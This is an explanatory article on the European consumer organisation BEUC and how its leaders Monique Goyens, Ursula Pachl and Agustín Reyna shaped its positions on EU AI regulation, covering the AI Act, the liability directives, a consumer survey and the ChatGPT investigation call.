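# BEUC's leaders on artificial intelligence: Monique Goyens, Ursula Pachl and Agustín Reyna

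## Who were BEUC's three main voices on AI, and what were their roles?

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is an umbrella body in Brussels that represents national consumer groups before the institutions of the European Union. It has commented on EU policy for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2018, mostly through three people, all lawyers. Monique Goyens was Director General until June 2024, Ursula Pachl was her deputy until April of that year, and Agustín Reyna succeeded Goyens as Director General.

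### What BEUC is

Consumer groups from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands founded BEUC on 6 March 1962, according to its *History*. BEUC stands for its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. According to its *Who we are*, it now has 42 members in 31 countries, including some outside the EU such as Norway and the United Kingdom, and a secretariat of more than 50 people. The members work in their own countries, and the secretariat represents them before the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which amend and adopt them. AI is one of many subjects the secretariat covers, along with food, energy, medicines, banking and telecoms.

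BEUC takes public money but no corporate money. Its income in 2024 was €6.8 million. The largest source, according to the accounts in its *Annual report 2024*, was an EU operating grant of €2.4 million, or 35.2%. Private foundations funded projects worth another 29.9%, and membership fees made up 27.6%. Full members pay 0.45% of their own income, according to BEUC's *Financial Information*. Including EU-funded projects as well as the grant, about 40% of the budget came from the EU.

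The grant is awkward because BEUC spends much of its time judging proposals from the Commission. In its sixtieth-anniversary booklet, BEUC (2022) argued that the grant allows it to be an independent voice against a "well-organised corporate lobbying machine". BEUC has an interest in saying so, but the argument has some merit. Millions of people each have a small stake in a rule on, say, credit scoring, and hardly any of them would pay a lobbyist to follow it.

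Under the statutes that BEUC (2020) adopted, a General Assembly of member organisations approves the work programme and the general policy objectives. Each full member has one vote on those questions regardless of how much it contributes, but bigger contributors have up to five votes on fees, elections and changes to the statutes. The Assembly elects an Executive for four years. The Executive currently has representatives from ten members, and its president is Arnold Koopmans of the Dutch Consumentenbond, according to BEUC's *Executive*. It proposes the policy objectives, appoints the Director General and decides what the Director General may sign.

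The Director General is a hired chief executive who also speaks publicly for BEUC. He or she runs the secretariat, is quoted in press releases and meets senior people. In 2024 BEUC issued 52 press reactions and gave 56 interviews. It also counted one meeting with a European Commissioner that year, eight with the Commission's directors-general or their deputies, and 169 with staff below those ranks.

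As deputy, Pachl was responsible for a set of subjects, including AI, rather than mainly acting as a general stand-in.

### Three careers

Goyens had the longest history in the field. She started in 1982 as a researcher at the Consumer Law Research Centre of UCLouvain, a Belgian university. The EU's first consumer programme was then seven years old, and by her own estimate Europe had only a handful of consumer lawyers. She told the story in her 2024 farewell post on BEUC's blog. In 1984, while working on collective redress, meaning legal action on behalf of many consumers harmed by the same conduct, she announced that she would not retire before the EU had a system for it. The EU adopted a directive on collective redress in 2020.

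Goyens led BEUC for almost 17 years. The closest personal involvement in technology policy she describes was a seat on the Commission's expert group on disinformation in 2018. (Pachl sat on the separate AI expert group.) By her own account, written six years later, Goyens was the only member who disbelieved the platforms' promises to handle the problem themselves, while the other members and the Commission were "still in honeymoon mode with Big Tech". She came away distrusting voluntary commitments by large technology firms.

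Pachl came to Brussels from Vienna, where she had worked for the Austrian ministry responsible for health and consumer protection and sat on the advisory board of a consumer information association (Principles for Data Economy, *Ursula Pachl*). According to BEUC's notice of her departure, she became a legal officer there in 1998 (BEUC, 2024). The Brussels think tank CERRE dates her arrival to October 1997 (CERRE, *Ursula Pachl*), but BEUC's date is preferable.

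Ursula Pachl became BEUC's Deputy Director General in 2010. In that role she oversaw its advocacy on digital rights, consumer rights and enforcement, and led the coordinated actions in which several national members complain about the same company at once. She also handled "better regulation", the Commission's procedures for consulting on and assessing its own proposals. These responsibilities suited AI policy well, because a new AI law raised questions about what companies may do with consumers' data, who would enforce the rules and how an injured person would get compensation. By November 2021 she was telling Table.Media that AI was "a hot topic here in Brussels at the moment" (*Ursula Pachl*, 2021).

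Reyna studied law in Córdoba, Argentina, moved to Belgium in 2009 for an advanced master's degree in information technology law at Namur, and later took a doctorate at Bremen. He joined BEUC in 2010, as an intern according to *New head of consumer group has AI, telco regulations in sights* (Armangau and Kroet, 2024). He then led the digital team and was responsible for copyright, data protection, telecoms and competition, according to his speaker profile, *Agustín Reyna* (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung). By 2022 he was Director of Legal and Economic Affairs and had five teams under him. *Agustin Reyna*, a profile from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), lists digital policy and enforcement among the five, so his responsibilities overlapped with Pachl's for some years before she left.

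His own speciality was competition law, and BEUC credits him with building up the practice through which it intervened in the EU's cases over Google Shopping, Android, Amazon and Apple. In the best known, Google Shopping, BEUC was a complainant. The Commission found that Google had used its dominance in search to make rival price-comparison services harder to find, and the EU Court of Justice upheld the finding in September 2024, 13 years after BEUC joined the case. After that experience, BEUC is unlikely to consider its work on a technology law finished when the law passes.

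### The 2024 handover

Both senior posts became vacant within a few months of each other. Pachl left at the end of April 2024, after more than 26 years. Reyna took office as Director General on 15 June, and Goyens stayed until the end of October to help him settle in.

BEUC does not appear to have announced a new Deputy Director General to replace Pachl, and her portfolio now seems to be divided. Cláudio Teixeira, the Head of Digital Policy, is responsible for AI. He is a Portuguese lawyer who worked at his country's representation to the EU during its 2021 Council presidency. He was already running the AI file under Pachl, and according to CERRE's *Cláudio Teixeira*, he has led BEUC's work on AI, digital services, telecoms and data protection since 2021. In December 2025, BEUC's *Legal and Policy Officer* (2025) advertised a post for AI and cybersecurity that reports to the Head of Digital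 Policy. Enforcement appears to have a separate manager, who also covers competition and consumer rights, based on a job notice from the same autumn, EUbusiness' *Legal and Policy Officer in Competition, The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC* (2025).

BEUC quotes Reyna, its Director General, on the big AI votes, so Pachl's role as public advocate on AI has in practice passed to him rather than to Teixeira. The policy team still does the detailed work.

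### Whose opinion is it?

This division of labour affects how much one can read into any given statement.

When a press release quotes the Director General or the deputy, it is safest to assume that the words are BEUC's position. For example, BEUC's press release on the European Parliament's 2026 vote on the AI omnibus, a Commission plan to delay and reduce parts of the EU's AI law, quotes Reyna saying that the text "still rolls back consumer protections and undermines fundamental rights" (BEUC, 2026). Reyna may well believe this, but a different Director General would very probably have said much the same, because the policy staff work out common positions with the members first. The quotation is also some evidence that BEUC's EU grant does not guarantee its agreement with the EU. Pachl told Table.Media that BEUC's task was to represent its member organisations and "thus indirectly" European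 consumers.

BEUC's full arguments are in its position papers, which name a staff member and usually not a leader. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), on the same law, lists Teixeira as "document coordinator" and gives a team address as the contact. These papers often contain the evidence and proposed legal wording for a claim that a press release makes in one sentence.

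Signed blog posts and interviews reveal more about the individual, mainly because they show what he or she chooses to bring up. In the official announcement of his appointment, Reyna named greenwashing, payment scams, unsafe products sold online and the price of healthy food as the problems consumers face, and did not mention AI. In the August interview, Armangau and Kroet reported that his main concern was that consumer law applies to AI-powered products, yet AI did not exist when legislators wrote it. This doesn't mean his interest in AI was new, since the AI Act had just entered into force and the interviewers were technology reporters. AI is a recurring concern for him, but his signed posts since then, which BEUC collects in *All posts by Agustin Reyna*, also cover energy prices, telecoms mergers and household savings.

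Goyens's farewell post is the most personal of these documents. It never mentions AI as a policy subject, but its six lessons on lobbying for consumers help explain how BEUC behaved in the AI debate. Several are about patience. Advocacy, she wrote, is a marathon, because each election brings new decision-makers and advocates must keep adding to their evidence and present their case again. On this view, making the same demand for years is a deliberate method. She also gave examples of individuals mattering more than institutions. In her view, the Commission's attitude to Google shifted in 2014 because Margrethe Vestager replaced Joaquín Almunia as competition commissioner. Michel Barnier, finding that bankers were steering the meetings on a common payments area, told them to let the consumer representatives speak.

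She also advised advocates to be polite, offer well-documented solutions, avoid "undocumented figures and baseless claims", and stop apologising for being an NGO. Her sharpest criticism was about the volume of material they produce. Policymakers already have far too much to read, and she complained of long technical statements, last-minute amendments and "alarming press releases at every single procedural step of legislation". She thought advocates should make one contribution when it can still change something. BEUC has not always managed this. It issued 52 press reactions in her final year, an average of one a week, although they were spread over every subject it covers.

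### The AI Act in outline

Most of what the three said about AI concerned the AI Act. This law regulates AI mainly by how it is used, with stricter duties where the possible harm is greater, and adds separate rules for the large models that many services share. The table follows the European Commission's description of the law and takes its dates from the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

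| Category | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Social scoring; harmful manipulation; emotion recognition at work or school, with medical and safety exceptions | Prohibition | 2 February 2025; a further ban on AI for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | The models behind services such as ChatGPT | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content; risk assessment and mitigation for the most advanced | 2 August 2025 |
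| Transparency duties | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that a machine is talking, or that content is artificial | 2 August 2026, with a grace period to 2 December for marking the output of some existing systems |
| High-risk systems, by use | Credit checks; hiring; pricing of life and health insurance | Conformity assessment before sale, and continuing duties afterwards | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, in regulated products | AI-based medical software | As above | 2 August 2028 |

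Everything else, which is most AI, carries no new duties under the Act, although older laws still apply to it.

Most of the rules concern high-risk systems. Before putting such a system on the market, a provider must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. An independent body must check this for some systems, while the provider may check the rest itself. The provider must also report serious incidents once the system is on the market. If someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision with legal effects for a person, that person can ask for an explanation. Fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches, and up to €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The maximum is the higher of the two figures, except for small firms.

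The borders between the Act's risk categories therefore matter a great deal to a consumer organisation. A bank's tool for scoring loan applicants is high-risk and must meet all of these requirements, while a shop's chatbot will normally have to do little more than tell customers that it is a chatbot. Much of the lobbying over the Act was about which category a product would fall into.

The Act treats general-purpose models differently because they have no single use to classify. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation). The developer must then test the model and reduce the dangers it finds. The Commission can change that threshold and designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

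The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2022, with a narrower definition of AI (European Parliament, *Artificial intelligence act*). Parliament and Council reached political agreement in December 2023. Goyens and Pachl were in office for the whole negotiation. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024 (European Commission, *AI Act enters into force*, 2024), less than seven weeks after Reyna became Director General. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the AI omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved them to the later dates in the table.

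## Why did Goyens and Pachl call for binding AI rules between 2018 and 2021?

Goyens and Pachl thought existing law left consumers badly protected when an algorithm harmed them, and that voluntary principles would not fix this. Goyens made the argument about existing law in 2018, three years before the Commission proposed an AI law. Pachl then joined the AI expert group, which the Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines, and used their publication to ask for legislation. By April 2021 a law was coming, and the debate was now about how much it should cover.

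### The 2018 statement

On 25 April 2018 the Commission published its AI strategy, and Goyens responded the same day. In BEUC's *European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later* (2018), she complained that the Commission had recognised the risks to consumers, such as discrimination and a lack of information, but had not committed to changing the law. She said companies should not use AI to "dodge responsibility for when things go wrong", such as when an automated car causes an accident or a home robot damages something.

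BEUC attached three legal updates to the statement:

- Companies should tell consumers when a product uses AI and how its algorithms work, and consumers should have a right to object to automated decisions.
- AI products should have their own safety standards, and market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police product safety, should have the powers to keep unsafe ones off the market.
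- New product liability rules should better protect people whom AI products harm.

None of this required a dedicated AI law. At this stage Goyens mostly wanted the EU to modernise rules it already had.

### Pachl in the AI expert group

The Commission set up the AI expert group in June 2018 and asked its 52 members for two documents, the ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. Pachl, who represented BEUC, considered the group "too industry-dominated", according to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, which is based on interviews with members. The two journalists counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby groups, compared with ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights and only four experts in ethics.

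Industry held 26 of the group's 52 seats, which was not enough to outvote everyone else but was a lot in a group looking for consensus. Pachl argued that some firms were also represented in more than one way. The software company SAP had its own AI expert in the group and was also represented through DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby association in Brussels. The group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection, which Pachl found "remarkable" given how closely AI depends on data.

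The members argued over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. Thomas Metzinger, an ethics researcher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining them. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI whose nature is concealed. The final guidelines contain neither the phrase "red lines" nor the word "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Metzinger blamed the industry members in general, while Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had played down the risks of AI and made sure that the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta.

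This account comes from the losing side, but Metzinger and Pachl agree with each other, and anyone can check that the words are missing. The split was not simply between industry and everyone else. Bergmann himself worked for a company, and two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw unless the group dropped a passage on long-term dangers such as superintelligent systems. That passage remains only as a footnote.

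The guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They list seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability, but companies do not have to follow them. Pachl said "Ethics are not enforceable protections" in BEUC's *AI ethic guidance a first step* (2019), a joint release with two other members of the group, the digital rights organisation Access Now and the consumer standards body ANEC. She wanted mandatory rules to make automated decisions fair, accountable and transparent. The three organisations asked the Commission first to map the laws that already applied to AI and find the gaps. They then wanted it to update those laws, check whether enforcement and redress worked, and create new consumer rights over algorithms.

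All three nevertheless supported the guidelines. This made sense because companies that had accepted in principle that people should be able to get an explanation of an important automated decision would probably find it harder to argue against a law requiring one.

Bonefeld-Dahl was much happier. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) she called the result a "breakthrough" and praised the diversity that Pachl thought was missing. She wanted public bodies, companies and citizens to try out the guidelines' checklist before the group finalised it, because she thought only a real-life trial would reveal a policy's unforeseen consequences. This is a decent argument about a technology that was changing quickly, since a rule written too early may regulate the wrong thing. It also suited her members, because a company that ignored the voluntary checklist during the trial, which ran until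 December 2019, risked no penalty.

### The June 2019 recommendations

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the policy recommendations. Klöver and Fanta reported that Pachl expected this to be difficult. The preliminary talks had already become heated, and DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws. The group had also suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the ethics guidelines, and the Commission wanted the recommendations by June.

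The group published 33 recommendations on 26 June 2019, and they seem to be what one would expect from that pair of drafters. In industry's favour, the group warned against "unnecessarily prescriptive regulation", preferred broad principles, and made many proposals for getting more companies to use AI. It also suggested considering whether data protection rules were too rigid about researchers' access to public data, according to Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019).

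Consumer and rights groups also got several things they wanted. The expert group recommended reviewing all EU laws relevant to AI and said that AI systems should tell people they are not human. It asked policymakers to consider a mandatory assessment for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. *An EU Approach to AI* (Ní Cheallacháin, 2019) notes that the group also called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale and for "risk classes" to keep regulation proportionate to the danger. The group also wanted stakeholders to "define red lines", bringing back a phrase that was missing from the April guidelines. This was weaker than the list Metzinger and Bergmann had drawn up, because it left others to decide what the red lines were.

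It is hard to say how much of this was Pachl's doing. The review of existing laws was the first item on BEUC's April list, but it was also the easiest to agree on, and the British trade association techUK welcomed it too. In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019), however, techUK complained that the calls for new regulation and oversight went against the original idea of a "flexible, evolving and voluntary toolkit", and wanted the Commission to wait for the results of the trial. So by June the group had moved at least some way from voluntary ethics towards law, as Pachl wanted.

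Critics on the other side thought it had not gone far enough. Access Now, Pachl's ally in April, welcomed the scoring ban but objected that the overriding aim was to spread AI as fast as possible (Access Now's *European Union*). The legal scholar Michael Veale criticised the group's representation and expertise, and its silence on power in the digital economy (Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*). Pachl's own complaint about the group's membership was similar, but she had helped to draft the text Veale was criticising.

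### The White Paper

Ursula von der Leyen, who became Commission President in December 2019, had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. BEUC wrote to three commissioners that month about how the EU should regulate AI (BEUC's *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019)). On 19 February 2020, the Commission instead published a White Paper, a document that sets out options for a law. The Commission proposed focusing in the near term on "high-risk" applications, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2020). A leaked draft had included a suggested five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places. In the final version, the Commission asked only for a "broad European debate" on the subject, MIT Technology Review reported.

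Goyens responded that Europe needed "binding and enforceable rules". In BEUC's *Europe's digital future must benefit consumers* (2020), she said consumers should be able to understand how companies use AI and its consequences, and to rely on protection if something goes wrong. Otherwise, she predicted, they would not take up the new services. That prediction was doubtful, because plenty of people use convenient services they don't much trust, but it was a sensible argument to make to a Commission that wanted more AI in the economy.

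BEUC and the Commission disagreed mainly about how legal duties should depend on an AI system's risk. The Commission was considering serious duties for systems above a risk threshold and few or none for those below it. BEUC wanted some basic duties, for example on fairness and transparency, to apply to every AI system, with stricter requirements as the possible harm increased. In a December 2020 factsheet, *Artificial intelligence must serve consumers, not harm them*, BEUC argued that a law for high-risk uses alone would miss many of the systems that affect people's everyday lives. One of its examples was personalised pricing, where a business combines data from, say, a fitness tracker and a browsing history to decide what to offer someone.

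### What consumers told BEUC

In September 2020 BEUC published a survey to support the case for legislation. Its member organisations in Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden had conducted it in November and December 2019. According to BEUC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a market research company put 22 questions to online panels of just over 1,000 people in each of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 in each of the other five countries. Agence Europe's *European consumers not very reassured about artificial intelligence* reports a total of 11,500 respondents. The company chose them by age, gender and region, and the organisers then weighted the answers by those factors and education to match each national population.

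Large majorities of survey respondents thought AI would be useful for predicting traffic accidents (91%), their own health problems (87%) or their financial problems (81%). They were less impressed by what they had already tried, and about 45% saw no added value in home virtual assistants. They expressed their worries when the survey asked whether they agreed with a series of statements and how much they trusted the authorities.

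| Response | Belgium, Italy, Portugal, Spain | Denmark, France, Germany, Poland, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that companies use AI to manipulate consumers' decisions | 64% | 52% |
| Agree that AI will lead to more abuse of personal data | 60% | 45% |
| Agree that it is unclear who is accountable if AI causes harm | 60% | 49% |
| Agree that AI will lead to unfair discrimination | 51% | 37% |
| Agree that users should have a right to say "no" to automated decisions | 77% | 66% |
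| Have low trust in authorities to control AI | 57% | 56% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. People in the second group of countries could answer "no opinion", but in the first group BEUC's members also used a postal questionnaire that did not offer this choice. Some of the gap between south and north may come from the questionnaire design rather than different attitudes.

Goyens took the results as support for the planned law, and said in BEUC's *Survey* (2020) that new rules were "urgently needed". She also overstated one result when she said that a majority of consumers do not trust that their privacy is protected when they use AI tools such as smart watches or voice assistants. For wearable devices, the share with low trust was 50% in the first group of countries and 45% in the second, which is a majority only if people with medium trust are counted as distrustful. For voice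 assistants, low trust ranged from 40% in Sweden to 71% in Belgium, so the claim was true only in some countries.

Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, attacked the survey in *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*. She pointed out that it asked about bad service from automated systems but not from human staff, so there was nothing to compare the answers with. It asked whether people should be able to refuse automated decisions but not whether they would pay more for the alternative. BEUC also kept the full results for its members, although EU money had helped pay for the publication.

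These are good points, and the figures on bad service are particularly weak. BEUC reported that 40% gave automated customer support the lowest score for the options it offered, but according to Chivot only about 15% of respondents had used such a service. The 40% is presumably a share of those users, or about 6% of all respondents, which BEUC's wording does not make clear. Chivot's last objection was to Goyens's argument about trust. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was supposed to make people trust digital services, and if they still didn't, she doubted that more regulation would help. Their distrust could equally mean that the GDPR was too weak or badly enforced, and the survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

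The survey is decent evidence of what people in nine countries believed in late 2019, when only 9% of them felt well informed about AI. The privacy professionals' association IAPP was less critical of it than Chivot and called it an "important piece of consumer research". But although 64% of people believed that companies manipulate them with AI, this does not establish that companies do. The answers also could not help anyone choose between BEUC's slope and the Commission's threshold, because both would have given consumers more protection than they had.

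### Four objections to the 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 and kept the threshold. BEUC raised four objections the same day in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) and developed them that October in a long position paper, *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021).

The scope was narrow because nearly all the duties applied only to listed high-risk uses. This left out smart thermostats and risk assessment for health insurance. The October paper also listed connected toys, virtual assistants and the systems that select what people see on social media among the omissions. BEUC wanted common principles for all AI and a longer high-risk list.

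The Commission wanted to ban AI that distorts people's behaviour, but only where this could cause physical or psychological harm. BEUC wanted the ban to cover economic harm too, such as when a system manipulates people into losing money. It also wanted protection for people in a temporarily weak position, such as the recently bereaved, since the Commission's draft protected only groups vulnerable because of age or disability.

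The proposal gave consumers no right to contest an algorithmic decision or to have a human oversee it, and no remedy if something went wrong. It defined "user" as the business or institution operating the system, not the consumer. BEUC asked for rights to an explanation, to object, to complain to an authority and to claim compensation, and for consumer organisations to be able to bring collective redress actions. This was the most basic of the four objections, because without such rights consumers would have to rely on a regulator to act.

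Many providers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance. BEUC thought an outside body should check compliance for every high-risk system, because the assessment involves judgements about people's rights as well as technical measurements. This would cost more and require enough competent assessors.

### An insurance price set by AI

To explain what was missing, Goyens gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to decide how much a customer pays. She said regulators should supervise this strictly and "at the very least" the customer should be able to find out how the insurer reached its decision and contest it.

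The proposal would have given this customer very little protection. The high-risk list did not include insurance premiums, so the strict duties would not have applied to the insurer. The ban on manipulation would not have helped, because an excessive premium normally causes financial loss rather than injury. The customer could have relied only on the disclosure rule for chatbots, if the insurer used one. Other EU laws gave people some rights over automated decisions, but BEUC considered these rights very limited in scope.

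Rights to an explanation and to contest a decision would solve part of the problem. If a customer's premium doubles because the system has confused them with another driver who had an accident, an explanation that mentions the accident reveals the mistake, and the customer can contest the decision to get it corrected. But if the data are accurate and the system charges more in certain postcodes, the customer can object and the insurer can reply that people there make more claims. Nobody can tell from a single premium whether the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity or income. Someone has to compare the prices of many customers, which is a good reason to involve a regulator as well.

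Explanations can also be hard to produce. Klöver and Fanta noted in 2019 that designers could make systems easier to explain but somewhat less accurate, and that researchers were still looking for an acceptable solution. The expert group had nevertheless accepted in its guidelines that people should be able to demand an explanation when AI has a decisive effect on their lives. Goyens wanted to make this a legal right, and the final Act partly did so for life and health insurance.

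### The Commission's case for a narrower law

The Commission defended its approach as proportionate, since AI is in a vast number of products, most of them fairly harmless, and each legal duty costs money. In its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, it promised to keep to the "minimum necessary requirements" and to intervene only where there was a justified cause for concern, now or in the near future. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that the rules would "intervene where strictly needed", meaning when people's safety and fundamental rights were at stake (European Commission's *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021)). The Commission's *Impact assessment* also considered mandatory requirements for all AI, whatever the risk. BEUC's graduated scheme was milder than that option, as most systems would have had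 only the basic duties.

The smart thermostat is a fair test of the two positions. There seems little reason to put its manufacturer through anything like the procedure for a system that decides who gets a loan, and BEUC did not ask for that. But even a basic duty of "fairness" would require the manufacturer to work out what fairness means for a thermostat and be ready to defend the answer. BEUC replied that nobody can list in advance every use that will matter. The Commission had built in ways to adapt the law as the technology changed, so the question was partly whether the EU would use them quickly enough.

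BEUC had a stronger argument about national law. The Commission wanted one set of rules for the whole EU, because differing national laws would create uncertainty and make it harder to sell AI products across borders. Its proposal therefore stopped member states from restricting AI systems unless the Act expressly allowed it. BEUC pointed out in October that this applied to every AI system, while the strict duties applied only to a few. A government that wanted to regulate insurance pricing could have been unable to do so, even though the EU had not regulated it. BEUC asked for an amendment to let member states set further limits where the public interest and the protection of individuals justified them.

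## What did Pachl say about AI liability, ChatGPT and the final AI Act?

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave injured consumers no right to compensation, which was one of BEUC's main objections to it. The Commission dealt with compensation separately on 28 September 2022, when it proposed a revised Product Liability Directive, for damage from defective products, and a new AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. Pachl welcomed much of the revised directive but thought consumers would hardly ever be able to use the new one.

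### The lawnmower and the credit score

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for the damage a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. If an AI-powered lawnmower runs over its owner's shoes because its software misidentified them as grass, the owner has to show that the mower was defective and that the defect ruined the shoes. With an AI service, such as a bank's credit scoring system, someone wrongly refused a loan usually has to show that the bank or the developer was at fault.

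In BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), Pachl said that with "black box" systems it would be "practically impossible for the consumer to use the new rules". She said consumers would therefore be better protected against a lawnmower that shreds their shoes than against a credit scoring system that discriminates against them.

The Commission had tried to make fault-based claims easier to prove. In such a claim, the consumer has to prove that the defendant broke a duty, that the breach affected what the AI system produced, and that this output caused the damage. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), a court would presume the link between the breach and the output if it was reasonably likely and the consumer had proved the other two points. The defendant could then try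 to disprove that link.

Suppose a loan applicant suspects that the developer trained the scoring system on poor data. She would have to show that the data fell below the AI Act's standards and that the refusal cost her money, but not how the bad data produced her particular score. This helps her, because the step she can skip is often the most technical. But she would still have to prove fault, which is what Pachl objected to.

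The rules on evidence were supposed to help with that. Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act, so a court could order the bank to show the applicant its records if it had refused. Her claim would have to be plausible, and the court would have to protect trade secrets and limit disclosure to what was necessary. If the bank was the defendant and ignored the order, the court would presume that it had broken the relevant duty.

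This would work well against a company that hides its records, but less well against one that hands over a thousand pages of technical documentation. Frederico Oliveira Da Silva, a legal officer at BEUC, said in a TechCrunch article, *Regulating the future*, that companies would write these documents for regulators, not consumers. The Commission replied that the consumer could use an expert, whose fees the defendant would pay if the claim succeeded. Few people would risk having to pay those fees themselves over a small loan.

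Consumers would have had less help with AI outside the high-risk category. The disclosure rules did not apply to it, and the court would have presumed the middle step only if it was excessively difficult to prove. The Commission also did not intend the directive to cover cases where AI only advised a person who then made the decision. A bank could have argued that its loan officer had considered the score and made the decision herself, which might have left Pachl's rejected applicant with no help from the directive.

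The Commission denied that it had proposed a lower level of protection for victims of AI. All products, including AI software, would come under the no-fault rules, which had never covered services as such. Philipp Behrendt, a product liability lawyer at Taylor Wessing, told TechCrunch that BEUC's criticism seemed to be "a misunderstanding". He was right that AI products would get the same treatment as other products, but Pachl's complaint was about services.

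Her comparison is still a little unfair. Someone refused a loan by a prejudiced human clerk cannot use product liability law either, and EU equality law already eases the burden of proof in many claims of race or sex discrimination. The gap between products and services is decades old, but AI makes it matter more because companies now automate so many decisions about their customers.

No-fault liability may also not suit credit scoring, because a system that refuses a loan may be working correctly, unlike a lawnmower that shreds a shoe. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" and wanted strict liability for some high-risk AI, but only presumptions in the consumer's favour for credit scoring. Making the lender prove that it was not at fault would have met most of Pachl's objection. The Commission rejected this because it feared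 higher liability risks would slow innovation and put companies off using AI.

### One directive passed and the other did not

Parliament and the Council agreed on the revised Product Liability Directive on 14 December 2023. Pachl was pleased, particularly that it covered software. In BEUC's *EU to better protect consumers in case defective products cause damage* (2023), she gave the example of a battery-saving app that makes a phone overheat and catch fire. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2023) questioned whether rules it thought were working needed an extensive overhaul.

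The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, and online marketplaces liable in some circumstances. The guide *EU Product Liability Directive 101* says that people can claim for psychological harm and lost or corrupted data as well as injury and property damage, and that the old €500 minimum no longer applies. Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves interinstitutional agreement on revision of Product Liability Directive* (2024) notes that courts may presume a product is defective when the case is technically or scientifically complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules apply to products that go on the market after that date.

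The directive covers more harm involving services than Pachl's contrast suggests. If defective diagnostic software leads a hospital to injure a patient, the patient can claim from the software's producer without proving fault, even though the hospital was providing a service. The rejected loan applicant still cannot claim under the directive, because discrimination and purely financial loss do not count as damage and the bank is not the producer.

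The AI Liability Directive would have been her main EU-wide help with such a claim, but Parliament and the Council suspended work on it until they had adopted the AI Act. The Commission updated its text in July 2024, but announced on 11 February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI, although Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the proposal was already in trouble. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, pushed strongly for withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, who was responsible for the proposal, was "not fully invested" in defending it, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* (2025).

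Parliament was also split. Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the file, kept working on it, but the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that in May 2025 the consumer protection committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October.

Reyna does not appear to have commented on the withdrawal in his own name, but BEUC responded on 7 April 2025 in a joint letter with five other organisations, including Mozilla and the digital rights group CDT Europe. According to CDT Europe's *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (2025), they wanted the Commission to start work on new rules with at least some no-fault liability. They did not ask it to keep the old text, which is consistent with Pachl's view that the text was nearly unusable.

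The signatories also argued that common rules would be simpler for business than 27 national regimes. This is true, but the withdrawn directive would not have simplified much, because the Commission had left the definitions of fault and damage to national law and member states could have kept rules more generous to claimants.

### The ChatGPT campaign

On 30 March 2023, four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a US group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission to halt further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models. Pachl responded by calling for EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots. In BEUC's *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), she argued that these systems might deceive and manipulate people, and that waiting for an AI Act that would take effect "years from now" was "not good enough".

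She was right about the timing, since the Act's first duties for the models behind chatbots came more than two years after her call.

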